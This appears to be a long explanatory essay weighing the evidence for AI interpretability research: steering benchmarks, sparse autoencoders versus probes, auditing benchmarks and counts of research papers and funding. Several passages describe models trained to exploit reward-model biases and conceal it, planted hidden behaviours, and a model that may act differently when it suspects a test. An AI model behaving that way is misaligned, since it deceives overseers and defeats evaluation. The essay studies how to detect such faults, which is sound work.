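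The theorem also compares a model with its explanation, not a readable model with an unreadable one. A generalised additive model is its own explanation, so there is no gap between the two, and the theorem does not establish whether a more complex model would predict better. A short program is also not necessarily readable, since programmers can write very short code that hardly anyone understands.

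A simple explanation could fail on many inputs. When a function's outputs are random, any explanation much shorter than the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this is true even of explanations slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong. For a function with about a million yes-or-no outputs, a program could store all but 1,000 of them, guess the rest, and be wrong on at most 0.1% of the inputs. But the outputs of a useful language model are far from random.

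Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capability, explanations people can understand, and negligible error at once. That would be a serious problem for a law that demanded a simple and perfect account of a whole model. But Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an explanation of one decision, and Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

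### What understanding gives back

If explainability work improves models, that gain offsets some of what a developer gives up to do it. Mosbach and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much interpretability work influences the rest of language research, using citation analysis and a survey of researchers. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), the study found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts, and that most of the citations do not credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Mosbach also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so its account of the study is well informed but not independent.

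Citations are an imperfect measure. A researcher may cite a paper out of politeness, or use an idea so familiar that nobody cites its source. Companies may also use interpretability to improve a product without publishing anything.

In some clear cases, explainability research has improved performance. Orgad and colleagues mention a robot-learning project that used influence functions, a form of data attribution, to find the demonstrations that were making the robot worse. With those demonstrations removed, the robot reached state-of-the-art results on 33% of the original training data. Orgad and colleagues also credit interpretability findings with inspiring representation fine-tuning, a way of adapting a model by adjusting its internal activity.

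A more famous example is Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. A transformer looks back over all the earlier text each time it writes a word, which becomes expensive when the text is long. Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the summary *h* with each new word *x*:

*hₜ* = *A* *hₜ₋₁* + *B* *xₜ*

In older models of this family, *A* and *B* were the same for every word, so the model couldn't keep a name while discarding a filler word. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the word.

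Gu and Dao made limited use of induction heads, which people sometimes credit with shaping Mamba's design. They used two artificial tasks to explain why a selective update was needed. One was to do what an induction head does, such as producing "Pettigrew" after "Mrs" because the pair has occurred before. They also tested Mamba on this task, and after training on sequences of 256 tokens, it still performed perfectly on sequences of about a million.

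Interpretability research gave Gu and Dao a good description of an ability that their model, Mamba, needed, and an easy way to check for it. They did not copy the circuit from a transformer, and their other task came from older work on memory in neural networks. The influence is easier to see in H3, a 2022 architecture that Dao helped design and that Mamba builds on. Its designers used tasks of this kind to find what older models lacked, then built a layer to supply it.

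### Whether faster progress is a benefit

Supporters of the capability-first view would welcome more cases like Mamba. People who want understanding to catch up with capability have reason to be uneasy, because the research they are counting on also makes models more capable. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a 2023 essay disputing most of the usual arguments for interpretability research. Soares wrote the same year that he still supported the research, but that interpretability researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance capability. He worries about what happens if the research succeeds. For example, a method that shows exactly why a model loses track of a long plan would also show developers how to fix it.

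Defenders of interpretability research ask for one major advance that depended decisively on looking inside a model, and there are few candidates. Some people mention Hyena, another alternative to the transformer, because its designers cited the work on induction heads. The study by Mosbach and colleagues also suggests that the direct effect on model building has been small so far. This is reasonable evidence that past interpretability work did little harm of this kind, but weaker evidence about future work, because the methods are improving and Soares was worried about what happens when they work.

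Another reply is that researchers can test a new method's effect on both safety and general ability, and prefer methods that improve the first without improving the second. That would work for a tool such as a detector of hidden faults. It works less well for a discovery like induction heads, because someone else may be the first to use it in a new architecture, years later.

Some people doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of progress, since a good debugging tool helps with whatever bug a developer cares about. Goodfire's work on hallucinations is an example, because a model that makes fewer false claims is both safer and a better product.

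If interpretability researchers at the leading companies stopped publishing, outside assessors would have weaker tools for checking those companies' models, while the companies could still use the results to build stronger ones. On present evidence, this seems a greater danger than published work occasionally giving developers an idea for a new architecture. Soares's advice makes more sense for the rare result that developers could plainly use to make a model more capable but that does little to help anyone check it.

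## Whether explanations help with practical tasks

Explainability research can be worth funding even if it never makes a model more capable, provided it helps people repair models, find their faults or judge when to trust them. Orgad and colleagues call an insight about a model actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They also want methods to beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, which is a harder requirement. A developer who makes a chatbot politer by amplifying one of its internal features has acted on an insight, but adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions might have worked better. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

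### Steering a model towards a chosen topic

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of making a model bring up a given concept. They used two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts at a time from Neuronpedia's labels for the models' sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they prepared 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. Each method then had to work the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was

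score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which also runs from 0 to 2 and counts as 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A model that babbles about the bridge and ignores the request therefore gets nothing.

The simplest method that uses internals is called difference in means. The researcher averages the model's internal activity *h* on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

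*w* = average *h* with the concept − average *h* without it

The researcher steers the model by replacing *h* with *h* + α*w* while it generates text, where α sets the strength. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
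| Representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Ordinary low-cost fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

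Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores for difference in means and the sparse autoencoder hardly changed. Prompting probably improved because larger models follow instructions better, so its lead may keep growing as models get larger. The second-best method, representation fine-tuning, grew out of interpretability research, so the result does not count entirely against that field.

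Methods that read a model's internals did better at detection, where three of them slightly beat asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. This is a weak success because counting words did almost as well. The linear probe was among the best at detection but the worst at steering in the table, presumably because it finds information the model does not use when it writes.

Wu and colleagues attributed the sparse autoencoder's results partly to poor labels, which tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas. When they used the training texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

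Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by choosing features more carefully. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", to find features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. They dropped features that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Because they kept only the best matches, their result shows that some features are good controls, but not that a developer will find one for any particular topic. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful in research than in products.

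### Detecting harmful requests

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team could measure how well an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activity, but nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check its features against. So the researchers chose detecting requests with harmful intent, a practical task that mattered to people outside the field.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks not in the training data. They also included traps, such as a harmful request inside a harmless instruction to repeat the text in capitals. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with new jailbreaks.

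The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt copy of the activity. On familiar requests it scored at most 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activity, but on new ones it scored 0.048 lower. The autoencoder evidently lost information that mattered most for new requests. The researchers could not determine why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones.

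This result favoured probes over sparse autoencoders, and the team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Probes also use a model's internal activations, and they need very little compute. Smith and colleagues expected developers to find many uses for probes in monitoring models for unsafe behaviour.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods improved results. The autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but including them brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the team found a strong baseline, although the researchers had wanted the autoencoders to do better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.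 But earlier successes were weaker evidence because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, each concerned a single example, such as removing a bias from one classifier, and the baselines varied in quality.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has a narrower purpose. According to Orgad and colleagues, it compares methods for locating the circuit behind a behaviour, and methods for locating a particular variable inside the model, such as the state in the Dallas question. Researchers previously had no common way to compare methods of either kind. A high score is good evidence that a method finds real structure in the network, but a developer who knows where the model represents Texas may still get better results from a prompt.

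### Searching for a fault nobody has described

In the steering and detection tests, researchers knew what they were looking for and could collect examples of it. Someone auditing a new model for unknown faults can't do that. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this difference to reconcile the good and bad results. He says sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but perform worse than probes and simple steering when researchers already know which concept they want.

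While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks without either the autoencoder or a manual inspection of the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data problems by using simpler methods, such as running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest.

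A clue about where to look can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. An auditor who tries 5,000 random prompts has only a 39% chance of seeing it. If a clue leads the auditor to a subject where the fault appears in 1 of every 100 conversations, 500 prompts on that subject give a 99% chance. A feature with a suspicious label could provide such a clue, but so could another language model that is good at generating revealing prompts.

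Amodei's example of finding a planted fault was Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Not all the teams had access to the model's internals.

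The game is good evidence that people can use a model's internals to find a fault nobody has described to them. It can't reliably show how much the internals helped, because with four teams and one fault, differences in skill could easily matter more than differences in tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that the game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

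*AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator, which can start afresh each time with different tools. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the agent's tools change only the prompt or the way the model generates text. Others, including sparse autoencoders and steering, work on the model's internals. The agent had the highest success rates with a third group of tools, in which an auxiliary model writes varied prompts for the agent to try.

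This is a cleaner comparison than the auditing game, and its result counts against using internals for the task where they were supposed to be most useful. It does not settle the question, because the agent may interpret features less well than an expert would, and planted behaviours may be easier to provoke than natural faults. But anyone who claims that internals are the best way to find unknown faults now has to explain this result.

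Methods that use a model's internals have a better record when the model might not cooperate. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test. Nanda stresses that the successful method was simple. Anthropic measured the difference in internal activity between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity. Telling the model it was not being tested would probably not have worked, because a suspicious model has no reason to believe the prompt. AxBench could not show this advantage of steering over prompting because it used topics that the models had no reason to avoid.

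The good and bad results are therefore compatible. Prompts and probes are usually enough when people know what they want and the model follows instructions, and studying the model's internals may help when either condition fails. There is still little evidence for the second claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behaviour tests handle badly.

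### What practitioners report

People who use explanations at work report more benefit from them than benchmark results show. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) said explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 11 (32.4%) said they had helped moderately. But 15 people, who may or may not be the same 15, also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

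Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge a possible selection bias, because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The sample is also small, so even if the 34 respondents had been chosen at random, the true share who found explanations very helpful could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. Of the 34, 24 had used feature attribution, so the survey is mostly about methods older than circuits or sparse autoencoders.

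The most common way to evaluate an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, which can easily go wrong. In the pneumonia case, a faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Doctors would have found this absurd, but it would have been an accurate description of the model's absurd rule. Someone who rejects explanations that conflict with expert opinion may throw out the most valuable ones. Eight respondents had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. When choosing a method, more people cited ease of use or popularity than rigorous research.

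### Whether people make better decisions

An explanation can make people trust a model more without improving their decisions. Suppose that a model advises a doctor on a yes-or-no question and is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, the doctor follows 90% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, and takes the other option whenever she rejects it. She then decides correctly in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases.

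If explanations make her trust all advice more, she might follow 98% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. Her accuracy would then fall to 80.4%, though she would probably say the explanations helped. If they mainly help her spot bad advice, she might follow 90% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong advice, and her accuracy would rise to 88%.

Twenty of the 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues wanted explanations to enhance trust, but greater trust could lead to either outcome. Finding out which requires giving some people the model's advice alone and others the advice with an explanation, then comparing their decisions, especially when the model is wrong. Such studies are rare in machine learning. Only four of the 34 had evaluated their explanations with user studies, and only 11% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed included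 one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a discouraging 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that practitioners could be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. Orgad and colleagues mention a more encouraging 2025 study, in which Schut and colleagues used internal representations to uncover new chess concepts that human players could learn. Chess suits this kind of research unusually well, because the best programs play better than any person and it is easy to check whether a player has improved. For a hospital or bank, a trial with its own staff would be better evidence than either study or the staff's satisfaction with the explanations.

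### A decade of mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that mechanistic interpretability has had long enough to prove itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the field rests on a false assumption and has produced almost nothing useful. They went through its record method by method:

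- From 2015, researchers generated pictures of what each neuron in an image classifier responded to, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
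- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. The parts they had identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In 2025, sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott blame complexity, arguing that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the rare cases, where risks often lie. This objection is strong against a scan meant to certify a whole model as safe, but much weaker against debugging, because finding one fault is useful even if the rest of the model isn't understood.

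Their list is also somewhat unfair. Saliency maps explain an output by pointing to parts of the input, and Barez and colleagues classify them separately from mechanistic methods. The baseline that beat the sparse autoencoders was a probe, which also reads a model's internals, so that result supports using simpler methods to read internals rather than abandoning the effort.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would mostly agree, since they recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. It studies patterns across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, which they compare to studying the weather without following every molecule. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this approach, because Anthropic subtracted a pattern of this kind. In AxBench, however, linear artificial tomography, a method from the paper that introduced representation engineering, steered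 even worse than the sparse autoencoder.

Potts gives examples to counter the criticism that interpretability research has produced little for the effort put into it. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising an image classifier to design a better one, which was state of the art at the time. More recently, he says, the discovery of register tokens (extra slots in which a network can store information) improved image models. He disagrees with people who say that interpretability is only analysis. He argues that the best methods lead directly to better models, and that leaving those improvements out of interpretability defines the field too narrowly.

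Potts defines interpretability so broadly, however, that almost every advance in AI counts as a success for the field, including Hendrycks's representation engineering. He is also reluctant to dismiss any field, because people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. This is a weak argument, since many other dismissed ideas really were dead ends. His defence deserves a hearing mainly because he is frank about the field's failures. He co-wrote *AxBench*, and he wants the field to produce more concrete improvements and rely less on safety as its justification.

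### Results that would change minds

Potts wrote in August 2025 that he would have been convinced interpretability can help with safety if it had played a meaningful part in dealing with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audit partly meets his standard, because it revealed a weakness in Anthropic's tests that the tests could not measure. But it did not lead Anthropic to repair the model or delay its release. It would be more convincing if developers found a serious fault through a model's internals after behaviour tests had missed it, confirmed it by other means and fixed it before release.

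Smith and colleagues could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if the method's main problems became much less severe, or if they found a particularly important and tractable line of research. They think that if the method were a big step forward, researchers would have less trouble finding compelling cases where it beats baselines. One more isolated success would probably not persuade them to return, since they do not treat any single result as strong evidence either way.

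Hendrycks and Hiscott do not say what would change their minds, but their complaints suggest they would need to see an explanation of a leading model that still held when researchers changed the data or the wording, did not take months to find, and let developers do something a simpler method could not.

Supporters of interpretability should also accept the result of a fair test, even if it goes against them. Researchers could ask the same investigators to find faults in models, with the same time and computing budget, and decide at random whether they may use a model's internals. The test should include some faults that a model hides when its input looks like a test. If access to internals did not help even with those, there would be little reason to expect it to catch what behaviour tests miss. If it helped only with those, developers would have good reason to pay for internal audits of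 their most capable models, and could rely on prompts and probes for the rest.

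## Whether explainability research is neglected

People who call for balance between explainability and capability research assume that the two are out of balance. Cambria and colleagues based their call on a count of papers, from which they concluded that "only a handful of works" were dedicated to explanation methods for systems built on large language models. Their count can't support that conclusion. Better counts show that explainability is a small but growing part of AI research, though its small size doesn't necessarily mean it is neglected.

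### From half a million papers to 35

Cambria and colleagues carried out a systematic mapping study, a survey that collects papers by stated search rules and sorts them into categories to give an overview of a field. They started with all 548,711 computer science papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2010 to October 2023, then added papers from leading AI journals. They chose 58 journals, but the database they used did not cover ten of them.

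The researchers kept papers whose title or abstract matched at least one term from each of two lists. The explainability list included "explain", "interpret", "black box" and "fairness". The language model list included "large language model" and the names of many models, such as GPT-4 and Claude. This left 1,030 papers. Many used a word like "explain" in its everyday sense, so the researchers went through the titles and abstracts by hand and kept 233. They could not fit that many into a survey, so they selected 35 by average citations per year.

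The search must have missed some relevant work. A paper that probed "transformer language models" for grammar, without naming a model or using the word "interpret", would have matched neither list. Much of the best machine learning research appears at conferences, and the study could include a conference paper only if there was a copy on arXiv. It could not include reports that companies publish on their own websites. The search also ended before most of the research on sparse autoencoders in language models appeared.

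### What the 35 papers can't show

Cambria and colleagues chose to discuss 35 papers, so that number does not measure how much research exists. The best figure for that in their study is 233, nearly seven times as many.

Selecting by citations may also make the proportions among the 35 papers differ from those among the 233. Suppose 180 of the 233 papers were attempts to explain models and 53 used explanations for some other purpose, but the 53 were cited more and took 18 of the 35 places. About half of the selected papers would then be attempts to explain models, compared with 77% of the 233.

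The study also has no count of capability papers for comparison. Dividing 233 by 548,711 gives about 0.04%, but most of those papers have nothing to do with language models, and many are older than large language models. The number of papers on language models would be a much better denominator. The researchers could have found it by running their second list alone on the records they already had, but they did not report doing so.

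They classed 17 of the 35 papers as trying to explain models and called this "most" of them, though it is just under half. Their table of applications lists these 17 and another 8 that use explanations to improve performance on some task. They then write that a "larger contingent" of the studies is task-oriented, with interpretability as a by-product, but their table lists more studies that try to explain models.

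The categories are also blurred. The 17 include a recommendation system and a method for answering questions more accurately. The 8 include a clear case of explainability research, an experiment by Turpin and colleagues which found that a chain of thought can misrepresent why a model gave its answer. Moving the clearest cases to the other side would leave the two groups about equal. That count would be fairer to the claim about a larger contingent but still would not support it.

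Finally, the papers do not add up to 35. The table lists 25, and the survey discusses 7 more that raise issues or propose benchmarks, for a total of 32. The missing three would not change the conclusion much, but readers cannot check how they were classified.

None of this means that explainability research was plentiful in 2023. It means that the study can't tell anyone whether it was.

### Counts with a denominator

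Measuring the field requires deciding what belongs to it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, counts articles on AI safety. It wrote its own definition of AI safety because, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, no authoritative one exists. The definition is very broad and includes explainable machine learning along with topics such as gender bias and data poisoning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 articles fitting this definition appeared between 2018 and 2023.

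Other counts cover less of the literature but describe it in more detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, searched the papers accepted at six conferences for keywords about responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness, explainability and security. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Stanford.

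| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI safety articles, 2018–2023 | all AI research | about 2% |
| Stanford HAI | responsible-AI papers, 2025 | papers accepted at each of four general AI conferences | about 8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 999 AI safety papers, 2026 | 11,979 papers accepted at two conferences | 8.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 657 interpretability papers, 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers accepted at three conferences | 1.2% |
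| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 255 company papers on safety and reliability, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,272 company papers on generative AI | 20% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 438 university papers on safety and reliability, same period | 3,140 university papers on generative AI | 14% |

The shares range from about 1% to 20%, mostly because they are calculated from different totals. ETO divides by all AI research, including work such as software that detects crop disease. The 20% is a share of the generative AI research published by a few companies, and much of the safety work in it is testing and alignment rather than explanation.

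Only one row of the table is about interpretability alone, and its 1.2% is probably too low as the share of papers on explainability as a whole. The language model that sorted the papers had a separate category for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, so some explainability papers will have gone there.

Another estimate comes from the Stanford figures for 2025, in which 405 of the 1,521 responsible-AI papers, or 27%, were about transparency and explainability. If the proportion was similar at the general conferences, explainability made up 27% of 8%, or about 2%, of the papers they accepted. A reasonable guess is one or two papers in every hundred, which would make explainability a small field.

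### Growing, but more slowly than the rest of AI safety

Interpretability has clearly grown as a share of conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 16,042 papers accepted at the three conferences from 2019 to 2022, of which only 114 were on safety of any kind. Even if all 114 were about interpretability, that would be 0.7%. The other 543 interpretability papers would then have appeared since 2023, out of 39,752 accepted, or 1.4%. The share has therefore at least roughly doubled, and the true increase must be larger, because adversarial robustness was the biggest safety topic in the early years.

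ETO's broader count grew quickly too, by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole grew about as fast. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put safety at 2% of AI research, for 2017 to 2022. This is weak evidence that the share is stable, because the two periods overlap by five years.

The Stanford series shows much less growth. Its count of papers on transparency and explainability fell from 393 in 2023 to 355 in 2024, then rose to 405 in 2025, only 3% above the 2023 figure. Over the same two years, the number of all responsible-AI papers rose by 53%, and the number on security and safety more than doubled. Interpretability may be growing because research on a network's internals is expanding while older kinds of explainability research is not, but this is only a guess, since the two counts use different methods.

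Interpretability's share of AI safety research has also fallen. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research aimed at understanding models made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 but only 32.5% in 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining chat models. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, 19 of them on interpretability, so classifying a few papers differently would change the figure a lot. The decline is still believable, because chat models created a great deal of new work on jailbreaks and safeguards. The number of interpretability papers may nevertheless have risen considerably, since the field as a whole has grown so much.

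Success can also distort these figures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had become standard practice and was no longer a safety topic. If probes become an ordinary part of monitoring software, people may stop counting papers about them as explainability research, which would make the field appear to shrink even as developers start using its methods.

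### People and money

Paper counts are a poor guide to how much safety research companies do. ETO's *AI safety* ranks companies by the number of safety articles they published from 2019 to 2024. The top ten include Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch is unlikely to do more than Anthropic to understand language models. ETO's broad definition of safety probably favours large companies with many kinds of AI product, and Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* also notes that not all safety research becomes a public paper. At the three machine learning conferences, where the definition of safety is narrower, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

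Staff numbers would be a better measure, but only rough estimates are available. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated how many full-time researchers work on each line of safety research:

| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks, including circuits | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
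| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Extracting knowledge that a model does not state | 20–40 |
| Comparing versions of a model | 10–30 |
| Matching a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 |

These add up to between 200 and 450 people. The number could be lower, because some researchers work on several of these at once, or higher, because the list leaves out some kinds of explainability research. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. For comparison, it estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through further training, which most developers do anyway to make a usable product. At the five large American developers it covered, the share of staff on safety teams of all kinds ranged from less than 1% to less than 5%.

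Other headcounts have similar problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted safety organisations and their staff, but a reader replied that it had left out dozens of organisations and was probably a significant underestimate.

Spending figures are even scarcer, because companies seldom separate interpretability from their other costs. A generous upper limit for the whole world is $450 million a year, assuming 450 researchers who each cost $1 million, including computing. Nathan Calvin attributed $500 billion in computing deals to Anthropic alone. Even if those deals were spread over ten years, $450 million would be less than 1% of the company's yearly computing bill. The comparison is loose, because the deals presumably run for years and mostly pay for training models and serving customers.

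Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of the most conference safety papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10). Arb Research also lists public bodies among the funders of interpretability work, including the US National Science Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, most of the growth in safety papers now comes from work without a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The rest presumably came mainly from ordinary university and company research, whose funding no one has added up. The field therefore depends less on a single donor than it used to, and its total funding is harder to estimate.

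Businesses that use AI also spend money on responsible AI. In a survey for the Stanford report, 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more in it. That covers specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice, but the survey gives no separate figure for explainability.

### When a small field is a neglected one

Capability research would be larger than explainability research even if both were valued equally, because training a frontier model costs far more than studying one and because capability research has many more branches. A sensible test for neglect is whether one more researcher or dollar would do more good in explainability than elsewhere.

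In a simple model, people who agree on the headcounts can still disagree about whether interpretability is neglected, because they differ on how important each field is. Suppose the value of a field with *n* researchers is *w* × ln(*n*), where *w* is the field's importance and the logarithm means that each extra person adds a little less than the one before. One more researcher then adds about *w*/*n*. If 300 people work on interpretability and 30,000 on capability, an extra person does equal good in either field when capability is 100 times as important. Someone who thinks capability is only 10 times as important should conclude that interpretability is badly neglected, while someone who puts the ratio at 1,000 should conclude that capability is.

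People who accept Amodei's premises will therefore see neglect in the same figures that don't worry Kapoor. Amodei also thinks growth is not enough, because explainability research can double every two years and still fall behind capability.

Some people who take the risks seriously still decided that interpretability had enough researchers relative to other safety work. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability projects in its winter 2025 group of about 80 fellows. It gave more places to evaluations and to methods for overseeing and controlling models. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability a "large and active research area" but worry that it lacks practical impact. If they are right, hiring more people to do the same kind of research would help less than changing what the field rewards.

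Demand from users is a better sign of neglect than the number of papers. In the Stanford survey, 36% of organisations considered explainability a relevant risk in 2025, but only 23% were actively addressing it. Both figures had fallen since 2024. For inaccuracy, the 2025 figures were 74% and 71%. Nearly all the organisations concerned about inaccuracy seem to be acting on it, compared with fewer than two-thirds of those concerned about explainability, possibly because no vendor has offered them an explanation tool that works.

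The strongest argument that explainability research is neglected is that few researchers can examine the most powerful models. Most interpretability methods require a model's weights, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and developers usually keep the weights of these models private. Researchers elsewhere mostly study smaller, open models and hope that the results carry over. So only a fraction of the few hundred people in Arb Research's estimate can examine the models that worry Amodei most. The number of papers published is a poor measure of this problem, because another thousand papers on Gemma-2-2B would not increase the number of people who can examine the internals of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

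## What peer-reviewed papers and preprints can show

Anthropic published the circuit for the Dallas question on its own website. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported its disappointment with sparse autoencoders in a blog post, while AxBench, which ranked them far below prompting, passed peer review at a conference. Peer review, in which other researchers examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is a poor way to decide which evidence to trust in research on language models, though many readers use it that way. Most papers circulate before anyone has reviewed them, and reviewers almost never repeat the experiments.

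### Who checks what

Researchers publish work on explainability in at least six ways:

| Route | Who checks the work | What they usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | an editor and two or three referees | the argument and evidence, often over several rounds |
| Reviewed conference | three or more referees and a senior reviewer | the same, in one round lasting a few weeks |
| Workshop | the organisers and a few volunteers | whether the idea is relevant and promising |
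| arXiv | volunteer moderators | whether the paper is scholarly and in the right category |
| Company website, including system cards | colleagues, and sometimes invited outsiders | whatever the company asks them to |
| Forum or blog | readers, after publication | whatever interests them |

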